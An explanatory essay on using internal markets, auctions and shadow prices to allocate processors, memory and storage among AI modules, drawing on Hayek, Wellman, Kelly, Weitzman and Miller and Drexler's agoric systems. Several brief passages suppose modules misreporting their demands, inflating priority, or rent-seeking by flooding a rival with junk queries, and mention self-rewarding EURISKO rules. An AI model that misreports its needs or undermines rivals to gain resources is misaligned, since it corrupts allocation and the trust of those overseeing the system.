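# Internal markets and agoric computing as ways to coordinate the parts of an AI system

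## The problem: dividing resources and work among the parts of one system

In an internal market, the parts of one organisation or machine buy from and sell to each other. Many firms charge their divisions this way, and since the 1960s computer scientists have built markets in which people or programs bid for machine time. Now that AI systems often consist of many parts sharing hardware, researchers have proposed running those parts as a market too.

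A software company might have 200 AI agents and 50 processors. Each agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, with tools such as a code editor. One agent is tracing a fault that has taken a customer's website offline. Dozens are writing tests, some are tidying documentation, and two have each produced a repair for the same bug. Only 50 agents can run at once, so the company needs a way to decide which agents run, which wait and which repair goes into the product. Real systems can be much bigger. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents ran at once in the group that solved the problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

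### Command and trade

Each agent in the example is a module, meaning a part of a larger AI system that takes inputs, uses resources and acts. A module can also be an ordinary program or a single model. The company could divide its processors among the modules by command, with a central controller, the orchestrator, keeping a list of jobs and assigning work and processors. With 200 agents this is hard to improve on, because a rule that puts customer outages ahead of documentation settles most cases and nobody has to keep accounts.

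Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economy of Minds* that an orchestrator becomes a bottleneck as the system grows, because all information and every decision must pass through it, and that the whole system stops if it fails. They add that the work of coordination grows in proportion to the number of agents. This last objection seems weaker than the other two. In the auction system they propose, every agent checks at every step whether its condition for acting holds, so the total work still grows with the number of agents, although it no longer falls on one module.

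When modules trade, each has a budget of tokens, and a processor-hour goes to the module that will pay the most for it. The agent tracing the website fault has a large budget and pays 40 tokens for an hour at midday. The documentation agents have 5 tokens each, so they wait until night, when the price drops to 3. None of the agents needs information about why midday hours cost more.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, called software that works like this "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. They predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", because every trade requires negotiation and bookkeeping, and for a small enough job this overhead exceeds anything a better allocation could gain. They took this point from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. On this view, the practical question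 is how large a job has to be to make bargaining over it worthwhile.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The best-known case for prices over command comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about whole societies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind has all the facts needed to work out the best use of resources, though he granted that if one did, the problem would be purely one of logic. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a certain machine is standing half idle or that a ship is about to sail with an empty hold.

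Hayek thought that reporting such facts to a central board would not work, because the board would rely on statistics. Statisticians get their totals by lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also change daily. He therefore argued that the decision must be left to the "man on the spot", who knows the local circumstances.

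This person, however, doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, and prices fill that gap. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears, and the price of tin rises. Some people then use less tin, others turn to substitutes, and the substitutes become more expensive too. Hardly anyone involved knows what caused the change or needs to, because the price conveys the information relevant to their decisions.

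Google's allocation of chips for training AI models shows the same split in knowledge inside one company. In *Quota Marketplace*, Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) report that company-level planners know the business goals but often don't know how urgent a request is or where the chips are needed. Engineering teams know those details but lack the overview. Google set up a market where teams spend credits on several hundred thousand chips, at prices that a program recalculates about once a minute.

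It is less clear how far the argument applies to software modules. The knowledge Hayek described was in people's heads, and much of Google's still is, but a module can often copy its whole state to a central controller in a moment. For such modules, the task Hayek considered impossible depends on whether one controller has the computing power to read and weigh everything in time. Perhaps it can do this for 200 agents, but it would probably struggle with many thousands, each producing pages of text.

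Hayek also conceded that even a single mind with all the data would not rework its entire plan after every small change. It would give each scarce resource a number representing its importance to the whole plan, and use those numbers to adjust its decisions. An orchestrator could therefore benefit from something very like prices without any buying or selling.

### The two jobs of a price

A price can provide both information and an incentive. The information alone is enough for a module instructed to drop any job worth less than the current price. If the price of a processor-hour doubles from 10 tokens to 20, the module will drop a job worth 15. The tokens need not be useful for anything, because the module would follow its instructions anyway.

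The module may belong to another company, or its training may have led it to pursue its own task even when this harms others. In either case, a price will make it give up the processor only if paying would set back its goals more than losing the processor would.

Hayek's side of the economic debate had already considered both incentives and information. As Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* recounts, Hayek's mentor Ludwig von Mises had stressed that socialism lacked both, and Hayek answered that planners would lack the information even if incentives were no problem. In a later passage, which Miller and Drexler quote, Hayek said that prices guide people less in "how to act" than in "what to do". Miller and Drexler applied this to programs, arguing that the aim is to steer their choices and that there is no point in trying to make software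 work harder. Still, Hayek also mentions "inducements" in his 1945 essay, and Sivan and colleagues say explicitly that their prices both give teams a reason to move to less crowded chips and show them which chips those are.

*Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) distinguishes trade between self-interested parties, who reveal private information only when they expect to gain by it, from ordinary resource allocation, where the true values and costs are available somewhere in the system. In ordinary allocation, a market is one way of doing a calculation and has to be compared with other methods on speed and convenience. Among self-interested parties, it must also get truthful information from participants who might profit from lying. A market can do the calculation well and still fail to get truthful information, so its success among obedient modules is weak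 evidence of how the same rules would work among modules with their own goals.

### When modules have ends of their own

Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal, and the party who carries it out the agent. The relation becomes difficult when the agent wants something different from the principal and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. (An AI agent is an agent in this sense too, but whether it has ends of its own is a separate question.)

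Goal divergence means that modules pursue ends that differ from each other's or from those of the whole system. It can arise because the modules have different owners, or because developers trained each one to improve its own narrow score. It also occurs among people who share computers. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, point out that schedulers with several priority levels have no automatic way to stop people from inflating the priority of their own jobs. If users can mark any job "urgent" without penalty, the label soon stops showing which jobs are urgent.

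Charging for priority deals with that trick, but it also gives modules an income to pursue. In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a module doing its work. If a search module covers its costs at 4 tokens a query but charges 7 because no other module can search, 3 of those tokens are rent. The payment itself mostly moves tokens from one account to another. The waste starts when the search module spends effort protecting its position, for instance by flooding a new rival with junk queries. Spending effort to capture income without adding value to the whole system is called rent-seeking.

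### Two auction rules

Many schemes for pricing machine time use auctions, and the auction's rules determine whether a self-interested module benefits from bidding what the time is actually worth to it. For example, three modules might submit sealed bids for one processor-hour that is worth 9 tokens to module A, 6 to B and 3 to C.

In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the hour is worth to them, A wins, pays 6 and gains 3. Could any of them do better by lying?

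- If A bids 7 instead of 9, it still wins and still pays 6. If it bids 5, it loses the hour to B and forgoes its gain of 3.
- If B bids 10 in order to beat A, it wins and pays 9 for something worth 6 to it, a loss of 3.
- C would have to bid above 9 to win, and would then pay 9 for something worth 3.

A module's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bids above its true value, the result changes only when the best rival bid lies between that value and its bid, and then the module wins at a loss. If it bids below its true value, the result changes only when the best rival bid lies between its bid and that value, and then it misses a purchase it would have gained from. Truthful bidding is therefore at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do. Economists call rules incentive-compatible when each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

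In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If A bids its true value of 9, it wins but gains nothing. It should bid less, a practice known as bid shading, and how much less depends on its estimate of what the others will bid. Suppose each module's only information about its two rivals is that their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12, and suppose the rivals bid two-thirds of their values. Each rival then bids below *b* with probability *b*/8, so a module with value *v* that bids *b* has an expected profit of (*v* − *b*)(*b*/8)², which is largest at *b* = 2*v*/3. Each module therefore does best by bidding two-thirds of its value when its rivals do the same, and the three modules bid 6, 4 and 2. Module A wins and pays 6, the same as before.

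Shading does little harm when the modules make similar guesses, because the hour still goes to the module that values it most. When their guesses differ, the hour can go to a module that values it less. If A bids 5 to try to get a low price and B bids 5.50, B gets the hour even though it is worth 3 tokens more to A.

The result for the second-price rule is also limited because it covers a single sale, while machine time is sold repeatedly. Suppose A could use the next hour just as well and expects to get it for 2 tokens. Waiting would bring a gain of 7, so A should pay no more than 2 for the current hour. If it bid its full value of 9, it could win the current hour at a higher price. AuYoung and colleagues note that second-price rules do not necessarily keep their advantages when demand changes over time. They chose a first-price rule for their own systems, partly so that the auctions would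 clear quickly.

With modules that obey, none of this matters much. Designers can instruct A to report 9, and it will do so under either rule.

### Sutherland's market for computer time

The earliest computing market that AuYoung and colleagues know of was for time on Harvard's PDP-1, a computer that many people had to share. Ivan Sutherland described it in *A futures market in computer time* (1968). Users bid tokens for blocks of time in advance, and those with more important projects received more tokens. According to Ygge and Akkermans, users learned to bid properly over time.

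In this small scheme, a high price for an afternoon block showed users that others wanted it, and their limited budgets gave them a reason to leave it alone unless they needed it badly. The scheme still relied partly on command, because somebody had to decide how important each project was before handing out the tokens. The auction decided only who used the machine at which hour. Google's administrators do much the same today when they allot credits to teams according to business impact.

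Such a scheme also depends on scarce tokens. AuYoung and colleagues write that a virtual currency must be "real enough" for users to prefer saving it to wasting it. If tokens are easy to get, everyone bids the maximum every time, and users go back to deciding who gets what by social convention.

Sutherland's idea attracted a few followers, but the pricing research of the late 1960s was short-lived. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues give two reasons in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*. The schemes were complicated for what they achieved, and the people sharing a machine mostly cooperated, usually under a single owner. Researchers turned to better scheduling instead. A company that owns all its processors, and whose AI modules follow instructions, is in a similar position and needs to know what advantage prices would have over a good scheduler.

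## Prices as a calculation among modules that obey

A company whose modules all follow instructions doesn't need prices as an incentive, but it may still want them to calculate how to divide resources among the modules. Suppose a coding module and a logging module share 12 gigabytes of memory. With *x* gigabytes, the coding module's work is worth 3 ln *x* to the company, and with *y* gigabytes, the logging module's work is worth ln *y*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so each extra gigabyte adds less value than the one before. The company wants to maximize 3 ln *x* + ln *y* while keeping *x* + *y* within 12.

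### Finding the price

One way to handle the limit is to put a price *p* on each gigabyte and subtract the charge for any memory beyond 12:

3 ln *x* + ln *y* − *p*(*x* + *y* − 12) = (3 ln *x* − *px*) + (ln *y* − *py*) + 12*p*

Mathematicians call *p* a Lagrange multiplier. Each of the two brackets on the right-hand side involves only one module, so once both modules have the price, each can choose its own amount without any information about the other. This way of splitting a shared problem is called dual decomposition.

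The coding module does best when the value of a little more memory, 3/*x* per gigabyte, equals the price *p*, so it requests 3/*p* gigabytes. The logging module requests 1/*p*. Their total demand is 4/*p*, which equals 12 gigabytes when *p* = 1/3. At that price, the coding module gets 9 gigabytes and the logging module gets 3.

No other split is better, because at these amounts a little more memory is worth 1/3 per gigabyte to either module, so moving some from one to the other gains nothing. The multiplier is also the shadow price, the gain in total value from one more unit of a scarce resource. A thirteenth gigabyte would raise the best possible total from 7.69 to 8.01, a gain of 0.32. This is slightly under 1/3 because memory becomes less valuable as more is added.

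A controller can find this price without seeing either formula. It announces a price, adds up what the modules ask for, and adjusts:

new price = old price + step size × (total demand − capacity)

Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for groping. Starting at 0.5 with a step size of 0.02, it goes as follows.

| Round | Price | Coding module asks for | Logging module asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
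| 1 | 0.500 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 7.14 | 2.38 | 9.52 |
| 3 | 0.370 | 8.10 | 2.70 | 10.80 |
| 4 | 0.346 | 8.66 | 2.89 | 11.55 |
| 5 | 0.337 | 8.89 | 2.96 | 11.86 |

In this example, a scheduler that had the formulas could skip the rounds and divide the memory 3 to 1. The rounds are more useful when a module's value is hard to write as a formula, since the module only has to send one number at a time. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), thought economists exaggerated this advantage. He argued that the centre needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, and that it could equally announce quantities in each round and collect marginal costs. That seems correct for obedient modules, and for them the choice between prices and quantities is mostly a matter of engineering convenience.

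The calculation also depends on honest requests. If the logging module can claim a weight of 3 without penalty, it asks for 3/*p*, the price settles at 0.5, and the memory splits 6 and 6. The logging module's work gains 0.69 in value, while the coding module's loses 1.22. Demand still equals capacity, so the controller can't detect the problem.

A payment that hurts would change this. If the module had to give up something it valued as highly as its own output, the false claim would cost it 3 for memory worth 1.79 to it, whereas the honest request costs 1 for memory worth 1.10. (A module big enough to move the price could still gain slightly by asking for too little.)

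### Cargo, network traffic and language models

*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) turned this kind of calculation into a general programming method. Its system, WALRAS, has a separate auction for each good. Modules send each auction a curve showing how much they would buy or sell at every price, assuming other prices stay fixed, and the auction searches for the price at which supply meets demand.

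In the test problem, two shippers each had to move 10 units of cargo, in opposite directions, across a network of four places. Their routes could share one link, and the cost per unit on every link rose with traffic. When the shippers split the cost of the shared link in proportion to use, the total was 1,143 units of resources, while the minimum possible was 1,136. The total was above the minimum because each shipper paid the average cost, which is less than the extra cost that one more unit of cargo imposes on everybody.

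Wellman then gave each link a carrier module that charged the cost of the last unit carried. The modules came within 10 percent of the best cargo movements after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1 percent after 72. Wellman returned the carriers' profit of 378 to the shippers.

The saving was well under 1 percent in a simulation on a single processor, and Wellman accepted that a purpose-built algorithm might do better. Both versions used prices and converged, but only the one with the right kind of price found the cheapest plan. Both assumed that modules take prices as given, a behavior that a designer can program in. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) point out in *MarketBench* that markets of this sort work when the participants can price their own costs accurately.

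The Internet does something similar, though no one designed it as a market. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a computer sends data faster and faster until a packet goes missing, treats the loss as a sign of congestion, and slows down. It has no information about how many other computers are using the same links. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, showed how to read this as a price calculation in which a link's price is the rate of lost or marked packets on it.

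In the simplest version of Kelly's model, each flow of data has a weight *w*, and its rate settles at *w* divided by the sum of the prices along its route. With one link and weights of 3 and 1, this is the same as the memory example. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that under such rules the rates settle at an optimum for the whole network. The weight can be an amount the user pays or, among cooperative users, a number that involves no payment.

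Real TCP departs from this ideal. At the same rate of packet loss, a connection with twice the round-trip time gets half the speed. TCP also relies on obedience, since the sender's own software has to slow down when packets go missing. Its success shows that very simple signals can coordinate tens of millions of machines that obey them.

Developers of AI systems now use shadow prices too, usually with a controller that does all the calculations. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system that prices processing slots and memory on each device, then compares the reward from each request with the price of the resources it would use. The system must decide within milliseconds, so it adjusts its prices as it goes instead of solving the whole problem again each time.

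Other systems price the effort a model puts into a task:

- *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts one price on computation across many questions. At a price of zero every question gets the maximum budget, and as the price rises the easiest questions are the first to lose theirs.
- *ZEBRA* (2026) divides a budget among the phases of a job that several agents carry out. It estimates how much each phase improves with spending, then finds the price by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.
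- *CLAUSE* (2025) keeps separate prices for tokens, delay and the size of the database extract that its agents consult. At the optimum, each price equals the accuracy that one more unit of that resource would buy.

These are orchestrators with numbers attached to scarce resources, much like the single planning mind that Hayek imagined.

### Prices that don't settle

The step size of 0.02 in the memory example happened to work. At 0.06, the price eventually alternates between about 0.26 and 0.46 without ever settling, and the modules request 15.3 gigabytes in one round and 8.7 in the next. A very small step avoids this, but the price then takes a long time to settle.

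Delay makes the problem worse. Suppose the step size stays at 0.02 but the controller receives each report two rounds late. The price falls from 0.5 to 0.21, climbs to 0.61, falls to 0.17 and climbs to 0.73, because the controller keeps correcting a shortage or surplus that has already passed. The controller therefore needs a smaller step size when modules are distant and their reports arrive late.

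For network traffic, Kelly credits the corresponding limit to Vinnicombe. In the model's limiting case, the rates rise and fall once every four round trips. *Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks* (Paganini, Wang and colleagues, 2003) presents a pricing rule that stays stable for any network and any delays. Kelly noted the drawback that a flow's share then depends on its round-trip time and on how many congested links it crosses.

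Modules' bids can also become synchronized. When Wellman had all the modules bid at once, they reacted to the same outdated prices and overshot together. Having them bid in random order stopped this.

A deeper failure appears in Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, where prices never settle even with perfectly smooth adjustment and no delay. Scarf's example has three traders and three goods, and it carries over to modules easily:

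- Module A owns one unit of processor time and wants processor time and memory in equal amounts.
- Module B owns one unit of memory and wants memory and bandwidth in equal amounts.
- Module C owns one unit of bandwidth and wants bandwidth and processor time in equal amounts.

The market clears when all three prices are equal. Suppose instead that processor time costs 2 and the others cost 1. A sells its unit for 2 and can afford 2/3 of a unit each of processor time and memory. B can afford 1/2 of each good it wants, and C can afford 1/3. Total demand for processor time is then exactly 1, so its price doesn't change, even though it is the only one that differs from the others. Demand for memory is 7/6, so its price rises, and demand for bandwidth is 5/6, so its price falls. As this continues, the highest price shifts from processor time to memory, then to bandwidth, then back to processor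 time.

In Scarf's proof, each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, which keeps both the sum of the squares of the prices and their product constant. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal. Prices that start out unequal have a smaller product, so they can never become equal, as they must for the market to clear.

*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports laboratory markets in which average prices circled in the direction Scarf's model predicts. But Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that an equilibrium can be unstable under one rule for adjusting prices and stable under another. Scarf also listed cases known to be stable. The most important is when all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases demand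 for the others.

The trouble in Scarf's market comes from the source of the modules' spending power. A higher price for processor time makes its owner richer, and the owner then buys more memory. A company that just wants the largest total value doesn't have this income effect, and with diminishing returns and small enough steps its prices will converge. The risk returns if its modules own resources and spend what they earn from them. Complementary resources, which are useful only together, are not enough to cause the trouble, because in Kelly's network every flow needs all the links on its route and prices still settle.

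### Resources that come in lumps

Memory can be divided finely, but many resources can't. Suppose a company has two processors. A training module needs both for a job worth 10, and a testing module needs only one, either of the two, for a job worth 6. The company should give both processors to the training module, but no pair of prices produces that allocation. Each processor must cost at least 6 to stop the testing module from buying it, so the pair costs at least 12, which is more than the training job is worth.

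A separate price for the pair solves the problem, for instance 9 for both processors and 7 for one alone. But *L* different items can form 2^*L* − 1 bundles, each of which may need its own price. For 30 items, that is more than a billion bundles.

Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. When the modules' values could be anything, that means a price for every bundle. The result holds even if every module is truthful. It applies equally to an orchestrator that collects reports and issues orders, so it isn't a reason to prefer command to a market. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, since even guaranteeing a better result than selling all the items as a single lot requires communication that grows exponentially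 with *L*.

Knowing something about the modules' values in advance does help. If the items are substitutes in the sense above, one price per item is enough. If they are identical, as processors in a data centre often are, a close approximation needs very little communication. Timing can bring the difficulty back, because an hour on a processor may be useless to a module that can't get the next hour too. Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues report in *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity* that their market methods worked well for some scheduling problems, but that others were fundamentally hard to decentralise.

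### When an order is better

In practice a controller often has to commit itself before it knows what a job will cost. Weitzman asked whether it should then order a quantity or announce a price and let the producer choose how much to make. With full information the two give the same result. Under uncertainty, Weitzman found that the expected advantage of a price over an order is approximately

Δ = σ²/(2*C*″) − σ²|*B*″|/(2*C*″²)

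Here σ² is the variance of the controller's error about marginal cost, *C*″ is how steeply marginal cost rises with output, and |*B*″| is how steeply marginal benefit falls. Under a price, a producer makes more when its costs are low and less when they are high, which saves σ²/(2*C*″). The subtracted term is the harm from producing too much or too little. A price is therefore better than an order when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when it is less steep.

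When σ² is 4 and *C*″ is 2, the price does better than the order by 0.5 if |*B*″| is 1, and the order does better by 1 if |*B*″| is 4.

Weitzman's examples of steep benefits include an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, and a factory where a shortage of one kind of ball bearing leaves other machines idle. Similarly, if an AI system is preparing a software release that needs six components by noon, and having only five would be useless, the orchestrator should order six. By contrast, a page more or less of documentation hardly matters, and a price lets the modules write it when processors are cheap.

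The rule matters less when the controller can revise its instructions constantly and the modules respond at once, as Weitzman acknowledged. The memory price in the earlier example can go through dozens of rounds before any module starts work. A training run that holds its processors for a week is closer to the case Weitzman had in mind.

Having many producers also strengthens the case for a price, because a price shifts work to the producers whose costs turn out to be low, and unexpected differences in their individual costs partly cancel out. If their costs are independent and have the same variance, the amount subtracted in the formula is divided by the number of producers. In the example where the order was ahead by 1, four independent producers would put the price ahead by 0.5. But this advantage disappears if all the producers' costs rise and fall together. The same tasks are probably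 hard for all copies of one language model, so a hundred copies may behave much like a single producer.

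## Agoric open systems: program objects that own, charge and pay rent

The price calculations above rely on modules that report their demands honestly. *Markets and Computation* and two companion papers from 1988 go further, proposing programs that own processor time and memory, sell services to one another, and disappear if nobody will pay for them. Miller and Drexler had in mind open systems, where software by many authors runs on many people's machines and serves owners with different aims.

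The participants in an agoric open system are called objects. An object can be a few lines of code or a large running program such as a database, so any module would count as one.

### Property rights for programs

In early software, any part of a program could change any data. As programs grew, faults became more common because one part would change shared data in a way another part wasn't written to handle. Object-oriented programming reduced these faults through encapsulation: each object keeps its own data, and other objects can only send it messages. A billing object can request a date from a calendar object, but it can't change the calendar's data directly.

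The agoric project grew out of a remark about encapsulation. In an interview published by Agoric, a company that Miller co-founded, Miller recalls explaining encapsulation to Drexler, who answered that it was like Hayek's account of property rights. Hayek argued that people who know little of each other's plans can still make their own if each has exclusive control of some resources. Encapsulation similarly lets programmers write parts separately and combine them later without the parts disrupting each other.

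The 1988 papers extended this kind of ownership from data to the machine itself. Many operating systems used a round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. With four processes, each gets 25 percent of the time. If one of them starts six copies of itself, it and its copies get 70 percent, and the other three drop to 10 percent each. *Markets and Computation* compares this to overuse of common land. If processes had to buy their time, the process and its copies would share one budget, so copying would not get them more time.

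Ownership also has to be hard to get around. The papers rely on capability security, under which an object can send messages to another only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. Object A can get access to object B in just three ways:

- A's creator already had access to B and passed it on when creating A.
- An object that already has access to B sends that access to A in a message.
- A creates B.

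Suppose a company gives only its accounts object access to its payroll object. A newly installed spell-checker then can't send payroll a message unless an object with access passes that access on. The payroll object doesn't have to check which object sent a message, so it can be very simple.

Designers have to build security in at the lowest level, because it depends on what programs can't do, and a layer on top can't remove abilities from the layer below. A secure language that runs on top of an insecure one will protect the programs written in it from each other, but programs in the insecure language can bypass it.

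Miller and Drexler (1988) argued in *Comparative Ecology* that such foundations could make theft impossible, whereas human societies have to catch and punish thieves. An object would have no way to seize another's memory or money. Fraud is harder to rule out, because the system would have to understand every promise an object might make and recognize whether the object had kept it. They also thought monopolies and economic slumps were possible, and suggested building such markets without special safeguards to see whether these problems appeared.

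### Money inside one machine

In the simplest version of the scheme, the owners of processors and storage charge the objects that use them. Those objects pass the cost on to the objects they serve, perhaps with a royalty for the programmer who wrote them, and the human user pays the final bill. If the user owns the machine and all the software, the payments return to the user, who pays nothing overall, but the accounts still show which activities are expensive.

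A single machine can have an official currency built into its foundations. For machines whose owners don't trust each other, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way to handle currency without a third machine that both sides trust to act as a bank. They expected many local currencies with exchange rates between them.

Objects can transfer this money but can't create it. Miller and Drexler saw this as protection against parasites, such as the rules in the AI program EURISKO that rewarded themselves. Two objects can't increase their combined balance by paying each other. They also have to pay for processor time, so they run out of money unless someone outside the pair pays for what they produce.

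*Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes how objects could pay for the work they request. An object that requests a service, the client, attaches access to its expense account. The object that provides the service, the consultant, takes its running costs from that account and attaches the same account to any requests of its own. To limit its spending, a client can instead attach a new account containing, for example, 20 tokens. It then can't lose more than 20, but the money may run out when the job is almost finished.

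### The escalator auction

Selling processor time by auction is difficult because a process can't do anything, including bid, unless it has the processor. Miller and Drexler compared this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". If a process leaves a bid of 10 and goes to sleep while the price stays at 15, it never runs, so it can't check the price and raise its bid.

Their solution was to let bids rise automatically. They pictured an auction house full of escalators moving at different speeds, plus one that stands still for bids that shouldn't rise. The auction works as follows:

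1. A process chooses an escalator and an opening bid, gives the auction house access to an expense account, and goes to sleep.
2. Its bid rises at the escalator's rate. An opening bid of *b* on an escalator with rate *r* reaches *b* + *rt* after a wait of *t*.
3. At the start of each time slice, the auction house gives the processor to the highest bidder.
4. The winner pays the second-highest bid. If its account can't cover its own bid, it doesn't run, and the auction house enters whatever money it has left as a fixed bid.

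Suppose each slice lasts 5 milliseconds. Process A bids 0 at time 0, and its escalator raises the bid by 2 per millisecond. Process B bids 12 at 5 milliseconds, and its bid rises by 1 per millisecond. Process C places a fixed bid of 15. At 10 milliseconds, A's bid is 20 and B's is 17, so A runs and pays 17. B and C need only one slice each, but A has more work to do and bids 0 again whenever its slice ends.

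| Time (ms) | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 15 | A runs and pays 17 |
| 15 | 0 | 22 | 15 | B runs and pays 15 |
| 20 | 10 | – | 15 | C runs and pays 10 |
| 25 | 20 | – | – | A runs and pays 0 |

If more bids like B's had kept arriving, C might never have run. A fixed bid is meant for jobs of limited value, which should run only if the price falls far enough.

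The second-price rule is meant to encourage truthful bids, but this reasoning fits the stationary escalator better than the moving ones. A's bid rises from 0 to 20 without its job becoming any more valuable, so the bid is more like a priority that grows with waiting time than a statement of value. Selling time repeatedly creates another problem, because C might get a cheaper slice later by bidding less now.

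A process that keeps rejoining with a bid of zero gets a predictable share of the processor. If its bid rises by *R* per slice and the price is steady at *P*, it wins roughly *R*/*P* of the slices, so a process whose bid rises by 2 per slice at a price of 20 runs about a tenth of the time. If every process bids zero on the fastest escalator, they take turns, as under a round-robin scheduler. Programmers can therefore start with familiar scheduling and add more elaborate bidding later.

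The auction house can guarantee that a process eventually runs by capping opening bids. With a cap of 12, a bid on A's escalator passes the cap after 6 milliseconds. If that escalator is the fastest, no later bid can then overtake the first, and only a limited number of earlier bids can be ahead of it. But an emergency job with a huge budget also can't overtake a trivial one that has waited long enough. The paper suggests the cap would be unnecessary where high prices drove away enough bidders or attracted enough new processors.

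The auction takes little computing because the time to add a bid grows only with the logarithm of the number of bids on that escalator. Miller said in the Agoric interview that the company planned to use the algorithm to schedule work on its blockchain.

### Rent for storage

Ordinary systems free memory with a garbage collector, a program that looks for objects that can no longer be reached from anything in use. *Incentive Engineering* proposes letting unwanted objects run out of money instead. (Rent here is just a payment for storage, unlike the surplus income that economists call rent.)

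Landlords own the storage and set the rent by auction. A landlord grants requests from the highest bid down until one is too large for the remaining space. Every tenant then pays that unsuccessful bid as the rent per unit. If no request may exceed 1 percent of the memory and demand is high enough, at least 99 percent will be in use. Tenants pay in advance, and the landlord evicts those that can't pay.

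A busy object pays its rent out of the fees it charges for its services. An object that is rarely used but still valuable, such as one containing plans for dealing with the next asteroid impact, can charge its clients a retainer, a regular fee for staying available. Each client can limit what it will pay, and the object stays in memory if the combined limits cover its rent.

An object can also use rent to decide what to keep. If a result costs 2 tokens to recompute and other objects request it three times an hour, storing it saves 6 tokens an hour. The object should therefore keep the result if storage costs 5 tokens an hour and discard it if storage costs 7. It can use a similar calculation to choose between fast, expensive memory and a slower disk.

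The scheme's clearest advantage is that it can remove loops of unused objects that cross company boundaries. Suppose object X on one company's machine refers to Y on a second company's, Y refers to Z on a third's, and Z refers back to X. Nothing else uses these objects, but each appears to be in use because another refers to it, so no company deletes its own. An older method moved all the objects onto one machine, where the loop was easy to spot. Companies that distrust each other won't agree to that, because it would expose the contents of their objects.

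With rent, nobody has to find the loop. If the three objects have 30 tokens between them and pay 3 a day in total, they will run out within ten days, however they pass the tokens around.

### When several clients share an object

Retainers create a free-rider problem. If two clients need the same object, each is better off if the other pays for it. A client that pays while its competitor uses the object for free has higher costs, so it loses business and may eventually disappear. Splitting the bill equally among clients doesn't solve this, because several clients can go through an intermediary and be charged as one.

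The proposed remedy, the dividend algorithm, turns the retainer into an investment. Every use of the object carries a surcharge, and the money goes to the clients that paid retainers, in proportion to what they paid.

In a simplified example, an object's rent is 10 tokens a day, and the first client pays all of it as a retainer. Expected use is 20 times a day, so the object adds a surcharge of 0.50 tokens to each use. The first client uses it 5 times and pays 2.50 in surcharges, then receives the day's 10 tokens of surcharges, for a net cost of 2.50. The second client uses it 15 times and pays 7.50. Each client therefore pays rent in proportion to its use, although only the first paid the retainer.

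But the surcharge depends on a forecast, and the clients that know most about future use may have reasons to lie. If the second client got the forecast raised to 40 uses, the surcharge would drop to 0.25 and that client would pay only 3.75, leaving the first to bear the remaining 6.25.

For this reason the paper rejects summing or averaging the clients' forecasts. Its payment rule lets clients with accurate forecasts gain at the expense of those with biased ones. A client that knew which way the others were biased could still profit from misreporting, but according to the paper, such knowledge should be rare.

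An object that can't pay its storage rent sends an alert to its clients, which pass it on to their own clients until it reaches one with enough money. If the messages travel slowly, the landlord may evict a useful object before the payment arrives. The paper describes this delay as the greatest problem with the alert method. It includes code for the method, but the code had not been run.

They also accepted that the scheme needs much more computing than ordinary garbage collection, and recommended it only for large, long-lived objects. Several of the algorithms depend on trust, because an object could keep the dividends it owes or attract clients by quoting a storage cost that is too low. They suggested that objects could use standard payment code, recognize other objects using the same code, and trust those. This seems workable, but it makes these payments most reliable among objects that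 follow the designers' instructions, which are the objects that least need a financial incentive.

### Agents and reputations

A simple object, such as a table for looking up names, can't be expected to negotiate over rent. *Markets and Computation* gives this work to business agents, programs that specialize in bargaining and choosing suppliers for other objects. Many objects can share one agent, which keeps the cost to each object low.

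An agent for lookup tables, for instance, might offer a fast version that uses a lot of memory and a slower one that uses little. It could supply a trial table, record how the client uses it, then switch to whichever version is cheaper at current prices. If memory became more expensive at midday, the agent could switch again.

Choosing a good agent is also difficult, so an object could employ another agent to choose. A programmer can end this chain of agents by fixing the last choice when creating the object. Objects with poor agents should tend to lose to competitors.

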